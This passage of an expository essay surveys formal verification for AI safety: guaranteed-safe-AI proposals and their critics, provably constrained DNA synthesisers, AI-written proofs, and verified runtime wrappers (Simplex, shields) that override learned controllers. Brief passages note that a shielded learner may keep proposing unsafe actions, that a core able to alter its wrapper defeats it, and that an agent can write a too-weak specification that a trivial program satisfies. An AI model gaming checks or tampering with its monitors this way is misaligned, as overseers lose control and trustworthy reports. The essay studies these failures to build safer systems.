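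Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for "only" starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful hostile AI may find that way. This is right for the incubator's program, where either all 4,096 readings pass, which is a proof, or at least one fails. But the theorem is about what follows from a stated set of axioms, and an attacker doesn't have to respect them. For example, heating a chip until it makes mistakes doesn't contradict a proof about the chip's design. Tegmark and Omohundro are aware of this and would like a proof that hardware can detect every physically possible attack. That proof would be about the physical world, so by Fetzer's argument it would depend on an accurate model of the hardware and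 the attacks.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches, in which a guaranteed safe system has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing. The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as something checks its outputs.

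Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
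| Specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 4: fuzzing, with automatically generated inputs | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They use "verifier" loosely, since the lower levels are forms of testing. Only levels 8 to 10 give what they consider strong guarantees. The grades don't measure how close anyone is to reaching a level, and nobody has a specification anywhere near level 7.

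A guarantee of this kind can't be stronger than its world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the loss. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

Suppose a controller makes one decision a second and ε is one in a million. The proof then supports a probability of staying safe of at least 92% for one day, but only 7% for 30 days. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong prediction needn't lead to harm. Someone also has to show by testing that ε is that small, because a theorem can't establish it. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take about three million correct predictions in a row, assuming the future resembles the test.

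### Objections and replies

Both papers drew criticism in 2024, much of it similar to Fetzer's. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and critics point out that no engineered system comes with a proof about its physical behaviour. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification covered flaws in the program's internal design, but not the landing or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Driverless cars also lack any proof that they won't crash, though their makers have good reason to want one.

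Omohundro has given two answers. The first is that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models built on them. This is a weak answer, because nobody can solve those equations for a living cell, or even for a glass of water in full detail. Engineers use approximations and check them by measurement. The second is that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that their safety can be proved. This is a good answer to the claim that verification is impossible in general, but a proof about a design still isn't a proof about an object. So the objection rules out certainty about physical outcomes, but a proof about what a program will output still holds, provided that somebody tests the physical assumptions separately.

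Critics also say that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen because it was unusually simple. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, reckons that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He has maintained Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software, and favours using verification alongside other methods. A chatbot's lies are no easier to model, because the harm depends on who reads them and what those readers do next.

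This objection applies to the broad claims, but the critics were wrong to extend it to the narrow one. Among the easier near-term goals, the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues lists "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which requires no simulated bodies. Defenders therefore have some grounds to complain that the critics attack a claim the paper never made. But a later example in the same paper has a system reject any sequence that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and another has an AI stabilise the climate. Tegmark and Omohundro's version, in which an AI would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", is as broad as the critics say.

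Some object that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the AI systems people fear most are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs to understand only one route to a disaster well enough for it to work, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every route.

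Hatfield-Dodds thinks the three-part scheme only moves the problem, since its designers must now convince everyone that the world model is accurate. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down. The bugs Fonseca and colleagues found give some support to that answer. If somebody had written down Verdi's assumption that requests arrive whole, a tester would have known to try sending a partial request.

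Even a perfect model needs data about starting conditions, and critics doubt that anyone could measure enough. When researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would take more than a million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer those facts from data and allow cautiously for what remains unknown. The result would be an estimate with a safety margin, which may be very useful but isn't a proof that no harm will occur. Narrow claims mostly avoid this difficulty. A machine that checks orders against a list needs only the order and the list, which are already in its memory.

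The last objection, which Tegmark and Omohundro raise themselves, is that an AI able to turn its own knowledge into verifiable code might have to be an AGI already, by which time it could be too late. They hope to avoid this by having a second AI extract the knowledge from the first one's network. That part of the plan looks less promising now that two leading interpretability teams no longer aim to fully reverse-engineer networks in the near term. Hatfield-Dodds adds that explicit software is unlikely to match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so developers would have a strong reason to keep using networks.

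Progress in theorem proving has so far supported the optimists. In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to reach the level of a human with a doctorate by 2026, and AI systems have since found new proofs and translated very difficult existing ones into a form that computers can check. But the critics had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. They doubted that it would help as much with modelling and specification, and better theorem proving does not resolve that doubt.

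### What a DNA synthesiser could be proved never to print

A DNA synthesiser makes molecules to order. The customer sends a sequence, which is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and the machine assembles it. Suppose the authorities keep a list L of dangerous sequences, each 200 letters long. The specification could be:

for every order s, if the machine prints s, then no sequence in L occurs anywhere in s.

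The control program compares every stretch of 200 letters in the order with every entry on the list, and starts printing only if none of them match. The proof is about as simple as the one for the heater. The program can reach the printing step only after every comparison has found no match, so an order that gets there contains nothing on the list. There are about 10^3010 possible orders of 5,000 letters, far too many to test, and the proof covers all of them, including any that a hostile customer might design.

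The guarantee doesn't cover a sequence that differs from a listed one by a single letter. The authorities could close this gap by also banning every sequence within ten letters of a listed one, a rule that is just as precise and as easy to prove. But some of the newly banned ones would be harmless, and some dangerous sequences might differ by 11 letters or resemble nothing on the list.

| Specification | What has to be true for it to prevent harm | Can anyone write it formally today? |
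|---|---|---|
| Never prints a listed sequence | The list contains every dangerous sequence | Yes |
| Never prints anything within ten letters of a listed sequence | Every dangerous sequence is that close to one on the list | Yes |
| Prints only sequences on an approved list | Every approved sequence is harmless | Yes |
| Never prints anything harmful | Nothing further, if the definition of harm is right | No |

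The last specification requires a formula that takes any sequence and returns whether it could harm anyone. Biologists have no such formula. Whether a sequence causes harm depends on what the molecule does in a cell, which cells it reaches, and what people do with it.

The third row comes closest to a proof of harmlessness. Dalrymple and colleagues call this kind of specification conservative, because meeting it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. It replaces the unsolved biological question with a finite list that experts can study one entry at a time. However, it stops the machine from printing anything new, which is what many researchers want a synthesiser for, and a machine that never prints anything would satisfy all four specifications.

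All four also assume that the machine runs the program in the proof and makes the molecule named in the order. A buyer can check the proof on a laptop but can't easily check that nobody has replaced the controller, so, as critics point out, the proof would have to come with physical inspections. This weakens the claim that anyone could confirm the machine's safety by checking a certificate, but it isn't a reason to leave the program unverified.

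### What cheap proofs change

Until recently, proofs took so much work that most developers didn't consider them. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 microkernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about 435 verified lines per person-year.

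Language models suit proof writing because a computer can check the result. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense, since the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would trust AI-written code with a proof over handwritten code without one. That trust depends on the checker and everything it runs on, and the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean showed that such tools can have flaws. But those flaws are rare, and developers can fix them once for everybody. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the verification company Galois, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps independently but still needed an expert to manage it.

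In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic announced that by October 2026 Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

The comparison with seL4 makes the newer project look stronger than it is, because seL4's proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while the newer project's proofs cover particular security properties. One of them shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, provided that the programs do only one thing at a time and that no input exceeds a set size. A library could satisfy this and still return wrong answers. The proof is still worth having, because it rules out memory errors for every input up to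 that size. It also withstands the objections to guaranteed safe AI, since it is about a program and not about the health of its users.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, funds a programme along the same lines called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It was meant to provide guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann describes the original goal as showing that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees.

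The second version, from May 2026, starts from a different problem. Ammann (2026) notes that AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than a team of people once produced in months, and the ability to check it has not kept pace. The programme now aims to close that gap.

| | First version (2024) | Second version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Use AI in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees | Verify software and mathematical models as fast as AI can produce them |
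| Technical areas | A language for world models and proofs; machine learning; real-world applications | Tools for fleets of AI agents that produce verified work; applications in cybersecurity |
| Fine-tuning frontier models to make them easier to verify | Funded | Money moved elsewhere |

The last row comes from *Safeguarded AI*, an account by HASH, a company in the programme. HASH says that frontier models improved so quickly that the fine-tuning no longer seemed necessary. The applications ARIA now funds are in cybersecurity, where the thing to be verified is a program and engineers can state many of the requirements exactly. The programme hasn't entirely moved away from the physical world, since Ammann expects the same gap to open in science, engineering and decision-making.

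### Who checks the specification

If AI can produce proofs easily, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. How hard that is depends on the property. "This program never reads outside its own memory" means the same thing for every program, so engineers can define it once and reuse it for hundreds of libraries. "This program does what its users need" requires a new specification for each program, and nobody knows how to write one for a chatbot's answers.

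Mistakes in specifications are harder to notice than mistakes in proofs, because a proof checker automatically rejects a faulty proof but cannot detect that a specification is missing a requirement. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent for a program that sorts a list, along with a specification and a proof. The agent writes the specification "the output is in ascending order", and the checker accepts the proof. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets that specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The agent left out the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

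Barwise warned in 1989 that people often make mistakes when they translate an English description into a formal one. AI has not been reliable at this either. On VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model tested wrote a correct specification, neither too strict nor too loose, for only about half of the tasks. It wrote a valid proof for fewer than one task in 20, so proofs were the bigger obstacle then. Models have since become much better at proofs and probably at specifications too. Progress on specifications is harder to tell, because the benchmark's designers had to supply correct ones for comparison, and an ordinary developer has none. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* calls for more benchmarks of this kind.

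Developers can test a specification much as they test a program. Fonseca and colleagues did so when they disabled IronFleet's handling of repeated requests and found that the program still passed verification. A developer can find the flaw in the sorting specification the same way, by replacing the program with one that returns nothing and seeing that it still passes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases in which two candidates differ. If one specification for the incubator requires the heater to be off at readings of 3,000 or more and another only above 3,000, a verifier can find that they disagree at exactly 3,000. Somebody who knows what the incubator is for must then decide which is right. If both specifications leave out the same requirement, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

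## A verified wrapper that can override the learned core

Nobody can write down everything a learned core should do, but a wrapper only needs a specification of what the whole system must never do. The line of code that switches off the incubator's heater at readings of 3,000 or more is about the simplest wrapper possible, because it can undo a bad decision immediately. A car takes time to stop, so its wrapper has to step in while there is still room to brake. Wrappers of this kind repeat the same steps many times a second:

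1. The core proposes an action.
2. The wrapper works out which states the system could be in at the next check if it carried out that action.
3. If a fallback controller could keep the system safe from all of those states, the wrapper lets the action through.
4. Otherwise the wrapper discards the action, and the fallback controller acts instead.

The fallback is a simple program that engineers have proved safe, such as "brake as hard as possible". It can be slow or clumsy because the learned core controls the system the rest of the time.

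### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at v metres per second towards a stationary obstacle d metres away, and the specification S is that the car never hits it. The core can accelerate the car at up to a = 2 m/s², full braking slows it at b = 5 m/s², and the wrapper runs once every T = 0.1 seconds.

Full braking from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. But if the wrapper lets the core accelerate, the car moves closer and gets faster before the next check. The wrapper therefore allows full acceleration only if

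d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

At 20 m/s, the car covers 2.01 metres during the cycle and reaches 20.2 m/s. It then needs another 40.80 metres to stop, for a total of about 42.8 metres. Below that distance, the wrapper overrides the core and brakes. If the core only commands the car to hold its speed, the limit drops to 42 metres.

The proof works one cycle at a time. A state is recoverable if full braking would stop the car before the obstacle, and the proof assumes that the car starts in such a state. If the wrapper lets an action through, the inequality ensures that the next state is also recoverable. If the wrapper brakes, the distance to the obstacle and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount, so the next state is again recoverable. The car is therefore in a recoverable state at every check, however long the journey, and never hits the obstacle.

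This argument holds however the core chooses its actions, provided that the readings are right, the brakes and engine perform as stated, the obstacle stays where it is, and the wrapper runs on time. These assumptions about everything outside the core are together called E.

Suppose the sensor reads 43 metres when the true distance is 38. The wrapper lets the core accelerate because 43 is above the limit, but at 38 metres even immediate full braking would not prevent a collision. If the sensor keeps overstating the distance by 5 metres, the car brakes one cycle later and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). The proof is still correct because it covers only situations in which E holds.

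An engineer who expects errors of up to 5 metres can have the wrapper subtract 5 metres from every reading. The wrapper then intervenes at a reading of 47.8 metres, and the proof needs only the weaker assumption that the sensor never overstates the distance by more than 5 metres. Somebody still has to test the sensor to check that assumption.

### Simplex, shields and monitors

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the general design, known as the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

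*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting method but not a fast, complicated one. They run the fast one through an interface that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a simple check tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow method sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

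In a physical system, a wrapper may be able to check whether the fallback could recover from the result of a command. That is enough for safety, even though the wrapper often can't check whether the command is the right one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle. The evidence for trusting this fallback was more than 25 years of use rather than a proof.

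Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Errors can be dangerous during training as well as afterwards. Their wrapper, called a shield, can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

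One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out at all times. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100 before the controller is allowed to close it again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. Closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

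A computer finds these limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It starts with every combination of water level and recent valve movements that doesn't already break the specification. It then removes any combination where a move by the environment could leave the controller unable to reach a combination still on the list. Each removal may leave other combinations without a safe action, so the computer repeats the step until nothing changes. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining combination. The game for the water tank has just 602 states.

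Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that nothing could then prevent. But it treats a very unlikely violation the same as a likely one. If every action carries some risk, such a shield would leave the learner with no allowed actions. This is one reason research continues on shields with probabilistic guarantees, including *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

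The game requires a finite list of states, but cars move continuously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes motion with differential equations and uses a theorem prover to show that a set of control choices is safe. A second tool turns the proved model into two monitors, each with its own proof of correctness. One monitor checks whether a proposed action is among the choices proved safe. The other checks whether the system's latest movement agreed with the equations, which gives some warning when E is false.

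### One theorem for every core

The theorems behind these wrappers have the same form:

for every core c, and every environment e that meets assumption E, the system made up of c, the wrapper and e satisfies S.

Fulton and Platzer proved a theorem like this for any reinforcement learning method, provided that the model describes the environment accurately. Alshiekh and colleagues derive their shield from a game that the controller wins automatically if the environment does something the model rules out. If a burst main sends 3 litres a second into the tank and the tank overflows, the theorem still holds, because the model rules out that inflow.

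The core can be a neural network with a trillion parameters, a random number generator or a person. In another of Sha's examples, a patient recovering from an operation can press a button on a pump for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump must be safe whatever the patient does.

Because the theorem holds for every core, it gives no information about the one in use. The braking theorem holds both for a network that drives perfectly and for one that steers toward every obstacle. This doesn't matter for S, and it is even an advantage, since developers can retrain the core as often as they like without redoing the proof, whereas every change to a model puts earlier test results in doubt.

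A proof about one particular core has to be redone after retraining, because the result may no longer hold. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) gives such a proof for a neural network that steers a simulated car. It constructs a boundary around the intended path and proves that, with this network steering, a car that starts inside the boundary can never leave it. The method worked for networks with up to about a thousand neurons, in a simple model of a car moving at constant speed. Unlike a proof about a wrapper, this proof establishes something about how the network itself drives.

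Fulton and Platzer's experiments show that the theorem implies little about the quality of the core. They trained a program to follow another car, with and without the monitors, and then tested the result from 12,848 starting positions. The table gives the outcomes after 100,000 training steps.

| Outcome | Trained with monitors | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes into the car in front | 0 | 10,492 |
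| Falls so far behind that it loses the other car | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 |

The monitored program never crashed, as the theorem guaranteed, but it did its job from fewer than 4% of the starting positions. According to the paper's text, it fell behind less often than the other program, but the figures show the opposite. The learning method was deliberately basic, so a program trained with a better one would probably follow better, but the same theorem would apply to it.

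A wrapper can even remove a core's incentive to avoid unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues considered the case where the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one that earns a reward. If the learner gets credit for that reward, it may keep proposing the unsafe action because it is not penalized for doing so. The shield's designers could penalize the proposal instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the learned policy may still include unsafe actions. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, and anyone who reused the core without it could see it act unsafely.

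### Fifteen simulated systems

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, measured what a wrapper prevents and what its drawbacks are. They trained neural networks to control 15 simulated systems, including a quadcopter, a car and a pole balanced on a cart, then used each network to help build its own fallback.

The fallback starts as a very simple program. One version, for keeping a pendulum upright, is a single line that multiplies the angle by −12.05 and the speed of rotation by −5.87 and adds the results to get the force to apply. A search chose these numbers to make the program act as much like the network as possible while avoiding unsafe states. A solver then looked for a set of states that included all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the program would never leave. If it couldn't find one, the method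 tried a smaller range of starting states and added programs to cover the rest. In operation, the wrapper predicts where the network's action would lead. If the result lies outside the proved set, the simple program acts instead.

Each system ran 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, making five million decisions per system. In seven of the 15 systems, the network never broke the specification and the wrapper never intervened. The table shows the other eight. The last two columns give the average number of steps each system took to settle into a steady state.

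| System | Violations by the network alone | Interventions by the wrapper | Extra running time | Steps to settle, network with wrapper | Steps to settle, fallback only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6% | 7 | 10 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 10% | 44 | 59 |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 5% | 146 | 514 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 9% | 375 | 644 |
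| Line of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 3% | 8 | 10 |
| Line of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 694 | 1,135 |

There were no violations with the wrapper. By the rule of three, a thousand clean runs would by themselves put the failure rate below 0.3%, while the proof covers every starting state in the specified range. However, the simulated systems obeyed the kind of equations that the proofs assume, so although the clean runs are evidence that the wrapper's code worked, they don't show that a real quadcopter would obey those equations.

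The wrapper usually changed few decisions. Even for the pole on a cart, it changed fewer than one in 2,700. For the line of eight cars, it intervened much more often than the network failed, because after each correction the network tended to propose another unsafe action. For the oscillator, it changed almost 2% of decisions, and about a quarter of those changes weren't needed to prevent an unsafe action.

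In all 15 systems, the network with its wrapper settled faster than the fallback alone, sometimes three times as fast, which is the reason to keep the network. The comparison doesn't include the network without a wrapper, so it doesn't show how much the interventions slowed the network, though the loss was probably small where they were this rare.

Zhu and colleagues also changed some of the systems after training. When they made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network trained on the lighter one violated the specification 77 times in 1,000 runs. The old wrapper's proof covered only the lighter pendulum, so they built a new wrapper in less than ten minutes, and it prevented all the violations. Training a new network of that size would have taken at least 25 minutes. But they knew that the pendulum had changed and by how much.

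### A fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of flight tests of a wrapper called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified for autonomy research. A human pilot took the place of the learned core. Guardrails blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly between them. It completed all 14 planned tests, including some in which the pilots tried to break the safety limits.

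Because skilled people were deliberately searching for failures, those attempts are more informative than the same number of ordinary flights. But fourteen successes are still very few. Even if the tests had been a random sample of the conditions the aircraft will meet, they would show only that the failure rate is no more than about 19%, with 95% confidence. So most of the case for the wrapper has to come from the mathematics and from tests of its assumptions.

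Engineers planning such flights don't rely on the wrapper alone. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) examines the hazards of a proposed test in which a neural network with a wrapper flies one aircraft alongside another. A safety pilot on board would watch for violations and could take over at any time.

### Conditions for the guarantee

A wrapper's guarantee depends on five main conditions. The table shows what could happen to the car if any one of them failed. In every row except the one about readings, the car starts 42.8 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s, with the core accelerating.

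| Condition | Example of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapper can observe everything S refers to | S also forbids blocking an ambulance, but the wrapper receives only distances and speeds | The car may block an ambulance |
| Every action passes through the wrapper | The core has a second connection to the engine, and the brakes never come on | Impact at 24 m/s |
| The readings are right | The sensor reads 43 metres instead of 38 | Impact at 7 m/s |
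| A safe fallback always exists | A wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s² | Impact at 9 m/s |
| The wrapper acts in time | The computer stalls, and the next check comes after 0.5 seconds | Impact at 11 m/s |

For systems that rely on cameras, the hardest condition to meet is being able to observe what S refers to. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex design as the last line of defence for robots and vehicles that use large general-purpose models. They point out that safety requirements concern objects and the relations between them, while a camera supplies pixels. If S concerns pedestrians, something has to recognise them, usually another neural network. The proof then depends on a contract about that network, so it no longer holds for every core.

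An incident in 2005 shows what can happen when a safety monitor can't override the system it monitors. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes how an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost engine power because some of its fuel tanks had run dry, although others held plenty. The computer that controlled fuel transfers between the tanks was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could give a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, and it still counted one of them as working. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

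The core also mustn't be able to change the wrapper. Sha lists this protection as a property to verify, and suggests putting the trusted part on a separate chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it. This protection is much harder to achieve if the core can write and run its own programs.

Wrong sensor readings led to an accident on an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008. Littlewood and Rushby attribute it to a poor method of filtering out false spikes in data about the angle of the wings to the airflow. They use it to show that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system that otherwise has backups. A wrapper that reads the same sensors as the core will usually make the same mistake at the same time.

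Fulton and Platzer tested what happens when the environment doesn't match the model. They gave the car a 5% chance of suddenly jumping 2 units closer to the one in front. Of the 12,848 starting positions, between 3 and 7 led to a crash with the monitored program, depending on how long it had trained, compared with more than 10,500 for the program without monitors. With a 50% chance of a jump, the monitored program crashed from 41 positions. The wrapper remained very useful although its theorem no longer applied, but this is an experimental result about one small simulation.

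It isn't obvious what a wrapper should do once it detects that the model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer's wrapper lets the core take any action, since the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. Rewarding the core for returning to situations that fit the model reduced crashes from 41 to 34. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) redesigned the Simplex architecture to handle some physical failures as well as software ones. It added a monitor that estimates how far the system has departed from its model, and a fallback controller that tolerates such departures.

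Acting in time can conflict with intervening as little as possible. Zhu and colleagues found that a more detailed description of the safe states gave the network more freedom but took longer to calculate. For the self-driving car, a more detailed description cut the number of interventions by 4% and raised the extra running time from 7% to 27%. The wrapper's safety proof no longer holds if a check takes longer than its cycle allows.

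### Allowing for a flaw in the wrapper

Even a careful proof may contain a mistake or rest on a false assumption. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how much such doubts should affect confidence in the whole system. They started from the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. Regulators required this system to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so simple that its design might be perfect.

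A car whose core and wrapper can both brake has the same structure. A demand is an occasion when the car must brake to avoid a collision. Let p_A be the probability that the core fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the wrapper is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system can fail only if the core fails and the wrapper is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect wrapper fails every time the core does. Whether the wrapper is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it has no bearing on whether the core fails on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

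probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B.

If the core fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the wrapper is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one demand in 100,000.

Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would be a mistake. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and two controllers each fail on a tenth of those and none of the rest. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000, so multiplying suggests that both will fail on one in a million. But even if their failures on the hard demands are independent, both will fail on one in 10,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues repeat the warning in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, and restrict the simple product to cases where one of the two controllers is simple enough that it might be perfect.

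The bound holds only if p_A is estimated from tests that resemble real use, with a reliable way of judging the results. If a hostile user can make the core fail at will, p_A is close to 1, and the bound rises to 10⁻², which is the doubt about the wrapper alone.

A "perfect" wrapper never fails in a way that matters for safety, so p_B must also cover mistakes in the specification and in the unverified code around the proof. Fonseca and colleagues found flaws of some kind in all three verified systems they examined, so 1% looks optimistic for software of that size. A wrapper that compares two numbers and applies the brakes is much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby think values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

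The core and the wrapper may also fail for a shared reason, such as a bad sensor or a misunderstanding about what the system is for. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for this, which makes the bound approximately C + p_A × p_B. With their suggested value of 1 in 100,000 for C, the total is 2 in 100,000. If a shared sensor is badly wrong on 10 demands in 100,000, the total rises to 11 in 100,000, and even a perfect wrapper would reduce it only to 10. Adding a second sensor of a different type would then help more than improving the proof.

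The bound covers only failures to act. A wrapper can also act when it shouldn't, for example by braking hard on an empty motorway, and it can do this at any time, whereas dangerous situations may be rare. Suppose a car needs emergency braking once in 1,000 hours and the system fails on 2 × 10⁻⁵ of those occasions, or once in 50 million hours. If the wrapper also brakes needlessly once in 10,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those stops causes a crash, needless braking causes a crash once in 10 million hours, five times as often as the system fails to brake.

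False alarms give designers a reason to limit a wrapper's power to intervene. Littlewood and Rushby think this is probably why the A340's warning computer ignored the separate fuel monitor. After the incident, investigators recommended that the monitor always be able to trigger a warning.

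## When safety depends on what the learned core says

The wrapper on the braking car could overrule any core because it had its own reading of the distance to the obstacle. Suppose instead the car has only a camera, and a neural network estimates the distance from the image. If the network estimates 80 metres when the obstacle is 30 metres away, the wrapper lets the car accelerate, because nothing else in the system could reveal the mistake.

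The same problem arises when the core supplies a judgement (such as whether a complaint justifies a refund) or content (such as the text of an email). The wrapper can block the refund or the email, but it cannot independently check whether the judgement is sound or the text is true.

### Proofs that depend on a contract

Engineers deal with this by dividing the argument in two. They choose a contract C, which states what the core must do, and prove that the rest of the system meets the specification S with any core that meets C. Somebody then has to show that the actual core meets C. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the basic rule of this method, which researchers call assume-guarantee reasoning. In words, it is:

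if the system meets S with every core that meets C, and this core meets C, then this system meets S.

For the car, C could be the condition that the network's estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 5 metres. If the wrapper subtracts 5 metres from every estimate, as it did for the inaccurate sensor, the braking proof still works. But the proof assumes C, so if the network violates C, the car can crash without contradicting the proof.

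A perception contract specifies how a network that interprets sensor data may behave. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the contract has to allow everything the network does, at least in some relevant part of the environment, and the system has to stay safe under any behaviour the contract allows. These requirements conflict. For a car, allowing errors of 20 metres instead of 5 makes the contract easier for the network to meet, but the car then has to brake much earlier.

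### A contract that a verifier proved

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, proved both halves of the argument for a simple simulated car. The car drives along a straight road 6 units wide in a crosswind whose speed can change by up to 1 per step. At each step, a sensor measures how far the car is from the middle of the road, with an error of up to 0.25, and a network adjusts the car's sideways speed.

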